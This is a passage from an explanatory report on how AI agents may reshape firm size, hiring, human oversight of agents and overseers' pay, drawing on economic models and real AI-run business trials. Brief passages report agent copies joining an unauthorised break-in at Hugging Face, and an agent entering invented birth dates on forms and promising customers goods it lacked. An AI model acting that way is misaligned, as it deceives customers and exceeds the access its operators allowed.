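Only the copying part of this exists today. Firms can run as many instances of a model as they can pay for and reuse the instructions and tools of a team that did well. The rest depends on abilities that current systems lack. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, and agents pass on what they learn mostly as text, like the 8,500 guides that Anthropic's staff wrote for their agents. Teams of agents still lose context in handovers. Hundreds of copies also joined in the unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, which casts doubt on Patel's expectation that the workers' goals won't conflict with the company's.

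Even with those abilities, Patel doubts that one firm would necessarily absorb the whole economy. A very large firm could plan efficiently and still drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses are the outside check that would reveal the drift. Patel also sees a new conflict between the AI managers, who would know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who would know roughly nothing. The shareholders would face the same problem as human overseers of AI labour.

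### Competence and coordination

Patel's essay gives no way to tell how much better agents would have to coordinate before firms grew so large. Imas and colleagues provide one by separating coordination from *competence*, or how well workers do tasks such as coding or writing.

In their illustrative economy, a firm with *m* workers, human or AI, produces this much per worker:

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

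*L* is the team's competence and *y* is its average coordination. The middle part is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small teams and then levels off. The last part is the cost of working with more colleagues, and it keeps growing as long as *y* is below 1. Output per worker therefore peaks at

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

| Average coordination (y) | Best firm size (m*) |
|---|---|
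| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Doubling workers' competence doubles their output but doesn't change the best size for their firm, because competence doesn't appear in the second formula. Better coordination does increase the best size, and the effect is much larger when coordination is already high. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.90 adds about ten workers, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds more than 1,500.

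Imas and colleagues use Ord's exponent for present agent teams, 0.48 to 0.68, as a measure of the same ability. With those values, the formula gives a best team size of two to four copies. The 1.75 is invented, so a firm shouldn't use the formula to plan its teams, but the result suggests that today's agents are far from the threshold.

In the model, people can also keep their jobs when AI outperforms most of them individually. Suppose a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Both skills are essential, so each person's weaker skill pulls their competence when working alone down to 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would have a competence of 4, well above that of each person but below that of the team.

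### Four kinds of AI

The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination, where everyone else scores 0.75. Without AI, these people form two firms of seven. A coordinator working alone would produce about 2.4 units, but adds more than 8 to a firm's output by helping the others work together.

Imas and colleagues then add AI copies that cost 1 each to run. There are two markets, one so large that a firm can always sell more and the other a small niche.

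| Kind of AI | Abilities | Size of AI-only firms | Human coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least average at tasks and coordination, but not better than the best people at every task | About 7 copies | All keep their jobs, but pay falls from 2.41 to 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | Better than everyone at tasks, with limited coordination | About 7 copies | Work with AI and earn 0.48, more than coders and writers |
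| Supercooperative | Coordination above 1, but not better than the best people at every task | One giant firm in the large market | Some lose their jobs |
| Superintelligent | Better than everyone at tasks and coordination, with coordination above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | All lose their jobs |

Supercompetent AI makes human coordinators relatively valuable because skilled copies are plentiful, but the skill of getting them to work together is scarce. These coordinators resemble today's overseers, except that they improve the copies' teamwork instead of checking their output.

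Once AI coordination passes 1, a larger firm can always undercut a smaller one. To produce ten times as much, a very large firm needs about 13 times as many copies when coordination is 0.9, but only about 8 times as many when it is 1.1. The niche has too few customers for a very large firm to use this advantage, so some people still work there. Coders and writers keep their jobs even alongside a superintelligent AI, partly because they will accept as little as a quarter of what a copy costs to run. Imas and colleagues apply this last result only to AI that has just become superintelligent, and don't say what would happen if it kept improving.

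If coordination improves further, the giant firm can supply the whole market with fewer copies, because each copy produces more and customers want only so much.

A legal requirement for human overseers would slightly raise the coordination AI needs for a firm to grow without limit, because the model averages coordination across all workers, human and AI. Suppose the law requires one person for every nine copies, and these people have a coordination of 0.75. If the AI has a coordination of 1.02, a firm with only AI workers could grow without limit, but adding the required people lowers the average to 0.993 and the best size to about 250 workers. If the AI has a coordination of 1.03, the average is above 1 even with the overseers, and the limit disappears. Real overseers might restrict a firm much more, because agents would have to wait for their approval.

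### Gradual and sudden displacement

Imas and colleagues show that people can lose work to AI slowly inside their own firm, or all at once when an AI-only rival takes the firm's customers. In both examples, they raise what people can earn elsewhere to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy.

In the gradual case, people and AI copies work together in one firm. AI coordination stays at 0.96. As the AI's score at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4, the firm needs fewer coders and writers, and by a score of about 3.3 it employs none.

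In the sudden case, the AI scores 4 at both tasks and its coordination gradually improves from 0.80. A balanced human team produces 13.8 units per person. At the start, according to the formula, an AI-only firm produces about 12.2 units per copy, so it can't compete on cost. When coordination reaches about 0.85, the two are level, and just beyond that point all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs. The AI firm that replaces them has only about eleven copies, so a sudden change doesn't require a giant firm or superintelligence.

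AI tends to displace human workers gradually when people and AI are good at different tasks, because mixed teams then outperform teams of only one kind. Displacement tends to be sudden when one kind of worker coordinates better, because adding the other kind slows the whole team down and firms do best with only one. As AI improves, an economy could go through a gradual phase and then a sudden one.

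A sudden switch would be hard to predict, because every coder and writer still has a job just before it happens. Tests of a single model would not reveal it either, because the AI's scores on the tasks stay the same.

### What the model assumes

Imas and colleagues stress that these are outcomes of a model, not forecasts. The giant firm depends on the strongest assumptions. Coordination has to stay above 1 however large the firm becomes, whereas in *Agensh* the gains shrank sharply beyond 128 agents. The market has to be almost unlimited. The price of compute has to stay fixed however many copies the firm rents, which a shortage of chips would prevent.

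The model also has only one kind of AI, people who never learn new skills, and competition so intense that no firm makes a profit. It leaves out the cost of checking work. If that cost grows in proportion to output, it gives large firms no advantage over small ones. If it makes up most of the total cost, it could cancel much of the gain from better coordination. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, rivalry between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single firm from taking over.

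Their distinction between competence and coordination is more robust than their numbers. Better individual agents and better teams of agents could push firm size in different directions. They suggest measuring how output changes as the number of identical copies grows, and counting rented copies alongside employees. Counting only employees would make a company with 30 employees and 3,000 copies look tiny.

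### The case for smaller firms

In Coase's theory, cheaper management makes firms larger, but cheaper buying and selling makes them smaller. AI agents could lower both costs. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, sets superintelligence aside and points out that agents may learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor suppliers very cheaply. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once and negotiate with all of them for months, because the only expense is compute.

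Suppose a firm needs a monthly market analysis. Doing it internally costs $10,000, of which $3,000 is management. An outside specialist charges $8,000, and finding, contracting and monitoring the specialist costs another $3,000, so the firm does the work itself. If agents cut the cost of dealing with the specialist to $500, buying the analysis for $8,500 becomes cheaper. But if agents also cut management to $500, doing it internally costs $7,500 and the firm keeps the work. The size of firms therefore depends on which cost falls further.

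Agents can also make markets worse. Shahidi and colleagues warn that applications and offers may become so easy to produce that they overwhelm whoever has to screen them, and that sellers may respond to well-informed buyers by making prices harder to compare. Either effect would give firms a reason to keep work in-house.

#### The headless firm

Klein and Wieczorek argue that the cost of using outside suppliers will fall further in fields where knowledge changes quickly. In their "headless firm", a personalised interface takes the user's request, a thin layer of shared technical standards passes it on and checks the result, and many small specialist agents compete to do the work.

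Shared standards matter because direct links between suppliers' systems multiply just as lines of communication do in a team of agents. Linking every pair of 50 systems directly would take 1,225 links, but only 50 are needed if each system connects to a common standard. Adding another supplier's system then takes one new link instead of 50.

The cost of checking can cancel this saving. That cost grows slowly if the firm can test each supplier's work separately and reuse the same tests, but it can grow faster if the pieces must all agree with each other, because the firm may then have to compare every pair. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect the arrangement to suit research, analysis and other work that people can easily review or undo, but to fail for a bank's core accounts.

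Klein and Wieczorek argue that a specialist can spread the cost of keeping knowledge current across many clients. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to keep a legal agent up to date with new rules. A firm that builds its own agent pays the whole amount, while a specialist with 200 clients can cover this by charging each of them $1,000. Updating costs less in slow-changing fields such as logistics and manufacturing, so Klein and Wieczorek expect AI-assisted management to make firms larger there.

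They haven't tested any of this on a large sample of firms, and they founded a company that builds this kind of system. They also expect a few huge companies to run the shared layer, with many small specialists around them and few mid-sized firms. The specialists may not stay small, because one that can serve 200 clients can probably serve 20,000.

Klein and Wieczorek disagree with Patel most directly about central planning. They follow Friedrich Hayek and Herbert Simon in arguing that no planner, human or AI, can process all the scattered information that a large, fast-changing system needs. Mega-Sundar would be such a planner. A superintelligent AI might process far more information than Hayek or Simon imagined, but it would still need to obtain it, and customers and rival firms have reasons to withhold some of it.

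### Data, scope and shared mistakes

Hadfield and Koh give two further reasons to expect concentration: the data agents generate as they work can improve the next version, and a firm can give that improvement to every copy at once. A firm with more work therefore gets better agents, which help it win more work. Human workers also learn from experience, but a firm can't copy what one employee has learned into all the others.

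Agents may also let firms spread into new industries. An agent trained for one field may turn out to be good at another, and lower coordination costs make it easier to run unrelated businesses together. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which, as these costs fall, an economy of many specialised firms suddenly becomes one with a few large firms, each active in many industries. They add that large firms don't always have market power, and that market power doesn't always harm customers.

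Concentration would make mistakes more dangerous if every part of a large firm relied on the same model. Hadfield and Koh compare this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a stock market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. But this risk depends more on the number of different models than on the number of firms, because a thousand small firms that all rented one model would be exposed in much the same way.

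### Start-ups with fewer managers

The best evidence so far on AI and company structure comes from start-ups. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared companies built around AI with other start-ups of the same age and industry. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, they studied nearly 2,900 companies backed by the investor Y Combinator and tens of thousands of others.

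The AI-native companies had 25 percent fewer staff than ordinary start-ups. The shares of managers and entry-level workers in their workforce were each about 15 percent lower, while the share of engineers was 13 percent higher. Their hierarchy was flatter by half a level of seniority. For example, if an ordinary start-up had 40 people, including 8 managers, its AI-native counterpart would have 30 people, including about 5 managers. There would be about five other employees per manager instead of four, a modest change compared with Patel's vision.

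The two groups had similar valuations, which Kim and Koning interpret as more value created per employee. A quarter fewer staff at the same valuation works out to a third more value per employee. But valuations reflect investors' expectations, and investors in these years were very keen on AI. Founders who chose to build around AI may have preferred small teams anyway.

Kim and Koning found that these start-ups not only added AI tools to existing work but also built AI into their products, which was a main way they grew without hiring many knowledge workers. A company that sells automatic contract summaries doesn't need to hire people to write them. An established law firm that gives its staff the same software still has its partners, clients and departments, so it may not become as small.

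Very small companies with huge numbers of customers also existed before AI agents. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014. Klein and Wieczorek cite the image-generation company Midjourney as a newer example, with fewer than 40 employees and an estimated $200 million in revenue.

Imas and colleagues collect other studies that point towards smaller teams. Software developers with AI tools worked in smaller groups, and in one field experiment individuals with AI matched the quality of two-person teams without it. Imas and colleagues think this fits their model, in which AI that is competent but coordinates poorly changes the mix of workers without producing giant firms. These findings are weak support for the model, because any tool that let one person do the work of two could have the same effect. A company can also use agents heavily and still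 grow, as Anthropic did when it tripled its workforce over the period that Wilmers and colleagues studied.

### Businesses run by AI

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the real disruption will come from companies with no human staff undercutting established ones. Displacement of this kind would be sudden. Andon Labs has tested how close AI is to running a business, first in simulations and then with real money, and the real businesses have been harder. Its simulated test, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes, gives an agent a vending machine business to run for a year and includes dishonest suppliers.

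#### The café and the shop

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an AI agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona hired the staff, arranged permits and ordered supplies, while people made the coffee and took instructions over Slack. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that no dish used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited memory, because earlier orders dropped out of the text it could process.

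The Stockholm café run by the AI Mona was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café's revenue. An AI manager is cheaper than a human one, but a business this small may be unable to afford either.

Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna, running on Anthropic's Claude models, hired two full-time workers. The shop also loses money, though *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) reports that the staff are content. In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and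 carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). The staff are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

In both businesses, the AI coordinates and people do the tasks, mainly because software can't pour coffee or stock shelves. Imas and colleagues expect the reverse from supercompetent AI. Several of the failures were in coordination, such as losing track of orders and forgetting rules, which fits their view that AI's ability to coordinate lags behind.

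#### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most recent test removed people from daily operations. Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* how Andon Labs had three leading models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The agents had bank accounts, web hosting and email, and could start helper agents. Each business had to sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

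| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra made the most profit over three days by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising, turned away customers it could have served and asked for human help 21 times. Fable sold reports for building permits and same-day funeral programmes, but spent heavily on advertising. Neon was the most independent, and it twice entered invented birth dates on forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Ranking by profit over such a short period rewards caution, so it is weak evidence of which model would run the best company.

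Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4 percent. At 4 percent, with the same average sale, it would have earned about $189 more per business and come close to breaking even, losing $14 per business, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil.

Those figures leave out the cost of compute, which Andon Labs didn't publish. At the $2 to $20 per agent-hour estimated earlier, a single agent working for all 77 hours would cost $154 to $1,540. Even the low estimate is more than the $140 that each of Fable's businesses took in on average.

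## What happens to jobs, hiring and pay

Except in experiments like those of Andon Labs, most agents still work inside firms that employ people, and many of those people now spend part of their day overseeing agents. Overseeing agents can become a job for large numbers of people only if the number of agents grows faster than the number each person can oversee.

### Factory controllers and checkout kiosks

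Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future of office work to the history of factory work. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs involved manual labour. As machines took over that labour, factory workers moved to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots, checking quality, handling breakdowns and doing some tasks that machines still can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to shift office workers towards overseeing AI in a similar way, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

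They also expect people to spend more time specifying what AI should do. People who outsource software projects already put a lot of effort into describing the product exactly. An agent may write a booking system in an hour, but someone still has to decide what happens when two guests want the same room.

This is a prediction about the mix of jobs, and it could come true while the number of jobs falls. If a company shrinks from 100 employees, 5 of them overseers, to 40 employees, 20 of them overseers, the overseers' share rises from 5 to 50 percent, but 60 jobs are lost.

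The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would also limit the number of overseers. They argue that a firm where people approve every AI action will either lose to less careful rivals or end up with people who approve everything without checking. They prefer audits, automatic cut-offs, and monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong, all of which let one person oversee more agents.

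In *The AI Labor Debate*, a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil gives an example of automation going badly for workers. A shop replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one employee to look after them. All the remaining work is supervision, and three of the four jobs have gone. The checkouts are cheaper to run, but shoppers don't buy four times as many groceries as a result. Tawil expects the same outcome wherever demand is more or less fixed. When mechanical looms spread in the early nineteenth century, hand-weavers' wages and employment both fell sharply.

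History also gives some reason for hope. Tawil notes that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940, so people in 1940 could hardly have listed the jobs that would replace their own. But *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide. Workers could turn to mental work when machines replaced their physical labour, and it isn't obvious what they would turn to if machines replaced mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that people would turn to controlling AI, so the outlook for jobs again depends on how many people that requires.

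### How much more work people would have to want

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, links this to the Jevons paradox, in which using something more efficiently leads people to use more of it. But if everyone in a profession became ten times as productive, they would all keep their jobs only if customers wanted ten times as much of what they produce.

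Lower prices create some of that demand. The *elasticity of demand*, ε, measures how much. If the price falls from p₁ to p₂, use grows by a factor of

(p₁/p₂)^ε

With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles use, and with an elasticity of 2 it quadruples use.

Suppose again that compute costs $5 per agent-hour and an overseer $100 an hour. The span quadruples with each row of the table, so firms must use four times as many agent-hours to keep employing the same number of overseers.

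| Span | Price of an overseen agent-hour | Price cut | Elasticity needed to keep all the overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | $25 to $10 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 20 to 80 | $10 to $6.25 | 37.5% | 2.9 |
| 80 to 320 | $6.25 to $5.31 | 15% | 8.5 |

A demand elasticity of 1.5 is plausible for something as useful as software, but 8.5 is implausible for most things. Once overseers' pay is a small part of the total cost, having each person oversee more AI copies barely lowers the price, so it attracts few new customers while reducing the number of overseers needed.

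The number of agents can also grow because compute gets cheaper, customers get richer or AI learns to do work that only people could do before. AI learning new work could add a very large number of agents, but it also displaces the people who did that work. If 1,000 agents replace 1,000 clerks and each overseer supervises 20 agents, the firm needs 50 overseers. To employ all 1,000 clerks as overseers, it would have to find customers for 20 times as much work.

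#### Checks per finished task

Because faster agents can lower the span without changing how many people a firm needs, it is safer to count tasks. If agents complete *Q* tasks an hour and each needs *a* hours of a person's attention, the firm needs

H = Q × a

overseers, even if they are busy every minute. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of plentiful oversight work requires *Q* to grow faster than *a* shrinks.

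*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains one way *a* could shrink. Its example is a data scientist who chooses a question, finds the data, analyses it, writes a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps, the person can check all three, or let each step feed straight into the next and check only the report.

Suppose each check takes 10 minutes, the person always recognises a failure, and the AI then tries again. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, checking all three steps separately takes 33 minutes per finished report, while checking only at the end takes 14. But if each step succeeds less than about 58 percent of the time, so many reports fail the final check that separate checks are quicker. A firm might see little change as its agents improve towards such a threshold, and then need far fewer checks once they pass it.

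Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people hand to AI tend to come in unbroken runs. They combined official lists of each occupation's tasks with records of how people use Claude, but a language model had to infer the order of the tasks. The calculation also favours chaining because it assumes that reading a finished report reveals a mistake in the data as reliably as a separate check would.

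### What employers say they are doing

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, describes 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that the companies were all in the United States and that the researchers chose them to cover a wide range of businesses, from hedge funds to trucking companies, rather than to represent the economy.

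Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, says that only two had dismissed people because AI had made their jobs unnecessary. Five others had dismissed staff who firmly refused to use AI. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) attributes about a third of the reduction in hiring to companies not replacing people who left, and most of the rest to companies expecting to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. Ten companies hired more because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

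In one case in the study that directly concerns overseers, a company introduced an AI tool to check documents against its approval rules. The company expected each human reviewer to handle twice as many documents, and it cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire the next year by more than 90 percent.

These figures are compatible with a growing team. Suppose the company had 100 reviewers and expected 120 percent more documents, so it would have needed to hire 120 people. If each reviewer handles twice as many documents, 110 reviewers are enough. The company then hires 10 people instead of 120, or 92 percent fewer, and nobody loses a job.

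Huxiu reports that the plan ran into trouble. Some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade people to take on twice the workload and considered offering gift cards. Overseers may not accept more work even when a tool makes it possible.

Other companies moved people towards oversight. Faisal describes firms that reassigned staff to work that AI couldn't speed up enough, such as code review and strategic decisions. At an engineering firm, coding agents increase the number of changes somebody has to review, so the firm may need more reviewers even as it needs fewer programmers.

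The study counts companies, so a company that hired one fewer person counts as much as one that hired a thousand fewer. It therefore can't show whether oversight created more jobs than AI removed. Its American focus also hides some losses, because overseas contractors would not appear in American employment figures. Nine companies cut outside contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services, many of them overseas, and one financial firm dropped more than 100 overseas data and software contractors.

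Anthropic has an interest in reporting few layoffs among its customers, and managers may be more willing to report a hiring freeze than dismissals. But the finding matches reports from human resources executives gathered by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. These executives see AI's effects mostly in merged roles and avoided hiring. SIEPR also cites evidence that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted business AI, mostly at firms that spent the most on it per employee. This doesn't show that AI caused the growth, because fast-growing firms may have more money for AI.

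### Young workers in the payroll records

Payroll records can show how many people a change affects, which interviews can't. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Within the same firms, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of experienced workers in the most exposed occupations held steady.

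An August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), under the same title, extends the records to June 2026 and leads with a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were now about 890, which is 19 percent fewer than the 1,100 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others.

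The 16 and 19 percent figures come from different measures. On the simpler measure, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring, as in the Anthropic interviews, and that total employment in the sample still grew by about 6 percent.

The shortfall remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs, or allow for rising interest rates and remote work. It also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But they point out serious weaknesses in the evidence that AI is the cause. Some of the shortfall appeared before ChatGPT existed, particularly around the pandemic. It shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, which could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI mostly affects graduate work. In a summary, *No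 Widespread Displacement* (2026), they add that the shortfall is smaller in national surveys, and that estimates comparing workers within firms have become more sensitive to the method used.

The records don't show how many workers oversee AI, because they classify workers by a list of occupations from 2010. A programmer who spends all day directing ten agents is still listed as a software developer. Young workers' employment fell where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements their work, especially for experienced staff. Experienced people may be directing agents that do junior work, which would fit a move towards oversight, or AI may be helping them do their own work better, with no agents to oversee.

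### Why unemployment has not risen

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which stood at 4.2 percent in June. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. McCrory also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Amodei had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

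The comparison builds on *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which introduced a measure called "observed exposure". The measure combines what language models could do in theory with what people actually use them for, and accounts for how much of that use is automation. This is more informative than a list of tasks AI could do, because a firm may have good reasons not to use AI for some of those tasks.

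The unemployment rate, however, is a poor way to detect missing hires. It counts as unemployed only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and one who goes back to university isn't counted at all. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this, and their method can detect only relative rises of about one percentage point or more. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 5 percent of the exposed jobs, and a fifth of them lose their jobs. Even if all those who lost their jobs became unemployed, the rate among exposed workers would rise by only about one point.

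According to People Matters, the March paper also found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 got jobs in highly exposed occupations had dropped by about 14 percent since 2022. McCrory agreed in July that hiring of young workers in these jobs had softened, so the two sets of results conflict much less than the headlines suggest. The unemployment figures are strong evidence against mass layoffs up to mid-2026, but they can't show whether overseers' jobs are replacing the junior jobs that firms no longer fill.

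### Where the next overseers come from

Demand has shifted towards people with experience. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company is hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Senior researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, but Claude can now do much of that work. Juniors now make up a much smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires.

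One explanation, from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is that AI is good at *codified* knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures, but worse at *tacit* knowledge, which people get from practice and from working alongside others. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, while overseers depend heavily on tacit knowledge. A junior analyst may know the formula for valuing a company, but a senior one has seen enough forecasts to doubt that its sales will double. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that AI raises productivity most on complex work, which also most needs human oversight.

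Juniors, however, get their tacit knowledge by doing the work that agents now do. Suppose a profession needs 1,000 senior overseers, each of whom stays for 20 years, so 50 retire each year. It takes ten years to become senior and half of all juniors leave before then, so firms need to hire 100 juniors a year. If they cut that to 40, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for ten years, because people already in training replace those who retire. It then falls to 700 after 20 years and to 400 after 30. A firm that notices the shortage in year 15 and starts hiring more juniors will get no additional seniors from those hires until year 25.

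Whether 400 seniors are too few depends on how many agents each can oversee. If each could oversee two and a half times as many by then, 400 could handle the original amount of work. If the amount of work had also grown tenfold, the profession would need 4,000. Firms that stop hiring juniors are in effect betting that AI will reduce the need for experienced people before the supply of them runs out.

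It may make sense for an individual firm to stop hiring juniors even if it expects a shortage of experts. Suppose a junior costs $80,000 a year in pay and $30,000 in a senior colleague's time, and does routine work worth $100,000. The firm pays a net $10,000 a year to train a future expert. If agents can do the same routine work for $20,000, the firm pays $90,000 a year more for the junior than for agents, all of it for training. Because the expert may leave for a rival that paid nothing for the training, each firm would rather other firms did it.

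#### Teaching people to judge work they no longer do

A law firm in Anthropic's interviews has changed how its junior lawyers learn because AI can now write first drafts of some legal documents. Instead of writing these drafts themselves, juniors review and correct the AI's drafts with senior lawyers. This keeps juniors in the firm and lets them see what an experienced lawyer questions, but the firm can't yet know whether they will become as good at judging drafts as lawyers who wrote their own.

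Juniors may not learn much from checking AI drafts. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment paid less attention when their AI system was more accurate, and a junior who mostly sees good drafts has few mistakes to learn from. A firm could ask juniors to write their own version before they see the AI's, or put errors into drafts for them to find. Both take time that brings in no money, so firms under pressure may skip them.

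Another company in the study decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could use AI to write their own database queries. Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. The company saves salaries now but may lose the people who would have noticed that a query counted some customers twice. Neely wants boards to track the junior posts their companies never advertise and to make somebody responsible for supplying future senior staff.

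Tawil recommends that governments try out practical training programmes and *wage insurance*, which pays displaced workers part of the difference if their next job pays less. Public funding addresses the problem of each firm leaving training to the others. But a course only partly replaces years of practice, and wage insurance does little for graduates who never had the better-paid job.

### What overseers earn

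An overseer who directs more agents produces more, but the employer may not have to pay for it. Suppose customers pay *v* for an overseen agent-hour. After paying for compute, the firm can afford to pay the overseer at most

s × (v − c)

an hour. If customers pay $25 and compute costs $5, an overseer with five agents brings in $100, which is exactly their wage. With 20 agents, the overseer brings in $400.

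If few people can oversee 20 agents well, firms will compete for them and their pay could rise towards $400 an hour. If many people can, rival firms will cut their prices instead. The price of an agent-hour will fall to $10, overseers will still earn $100 an hour and customers will get the benefit. If the job becomes so easy that firms can fill it at $50 an hour, the price will fall to $7.50 and overseers will earn less than they did with five agents.

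Overseeing AI could plausibly take less skill than the work it replaces, or it could still require expertise. Demirer and colleagues describe a firm that replaces several highly skilled specialists with a chain of AI steps and one worker, possibly less skilled, who oversees the chain and checks the result. But McCrory finds that people who know more about a subject succeed more often when they use Claude for it, and recover better when it makes mistakes. Pay will probably rise for overseers of work that only experts can judge, and fall for overseers who need only a checklist.

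The payroll records show neither change so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted employment but hardly changed base pay. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so this may be a poor guide to what a job will pay in ten years. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which a technology company might use to reward someone who directs a large amount of work.

The interviews suggest that employees have received little of the benefit. Among the AI uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent increased the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and 7 percent directly helped employees, according to Huxiu. One percent gave them more rest. Some employees therefore hid how much time AI saved them. One said helping to automate their own work would be like building their own coffin. Such reluctance could slow the growth of spans, because firms need experts' help to set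 up agents and judge their output. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's study of its own workforce suggests that technology companies give employees shares. Shares would let overseers gain from higher output even if their salaries didn't rise.

#### Managers whose staff are agents

Companies often pay managers more when more people report to them, partly because people are hard to recruit, motivate and keep. Agents don't need to be recruited, motivated or kept, and anyone with a budget can start a hundred of them. The number of agents is therefore a poor basis for a manager's pay. Directing three agents working on a merger may carry far more responsibility than directing a hundred sorting invoices.

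Paying managers by the number of agents they run would also encourage them to run copies they don't need, much as some managers try to enlarge their departments. A firm would do better to pay for the value of a manager's correct decisions and for expertise that is hard to replace. But when agents do most of the work, it is hard to tell a good manager from an average one with a good model. To separate the two, the firm would have to compare managers who use the same agents on similar work.

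#### The cost of replacing a worker with compute

In an economy where computers can do all relevant work, Restrepo argues, people's pay can't stay above the cost of the compute that would replace them. If replacing an hour of a person's work takes *k* agent-hours, the limit on the hourly wage is

k × c

If compute costs $5 per agent-hour and AI needs 20 agent-hours to do what a person does in an hour, that person can earn up to $100 an hour. If better AI does the same work in one agent-hour, the limit falls to $5. If a chip shortage then raises the price of compute to $50 per agent-hour, the limit rises to $50.

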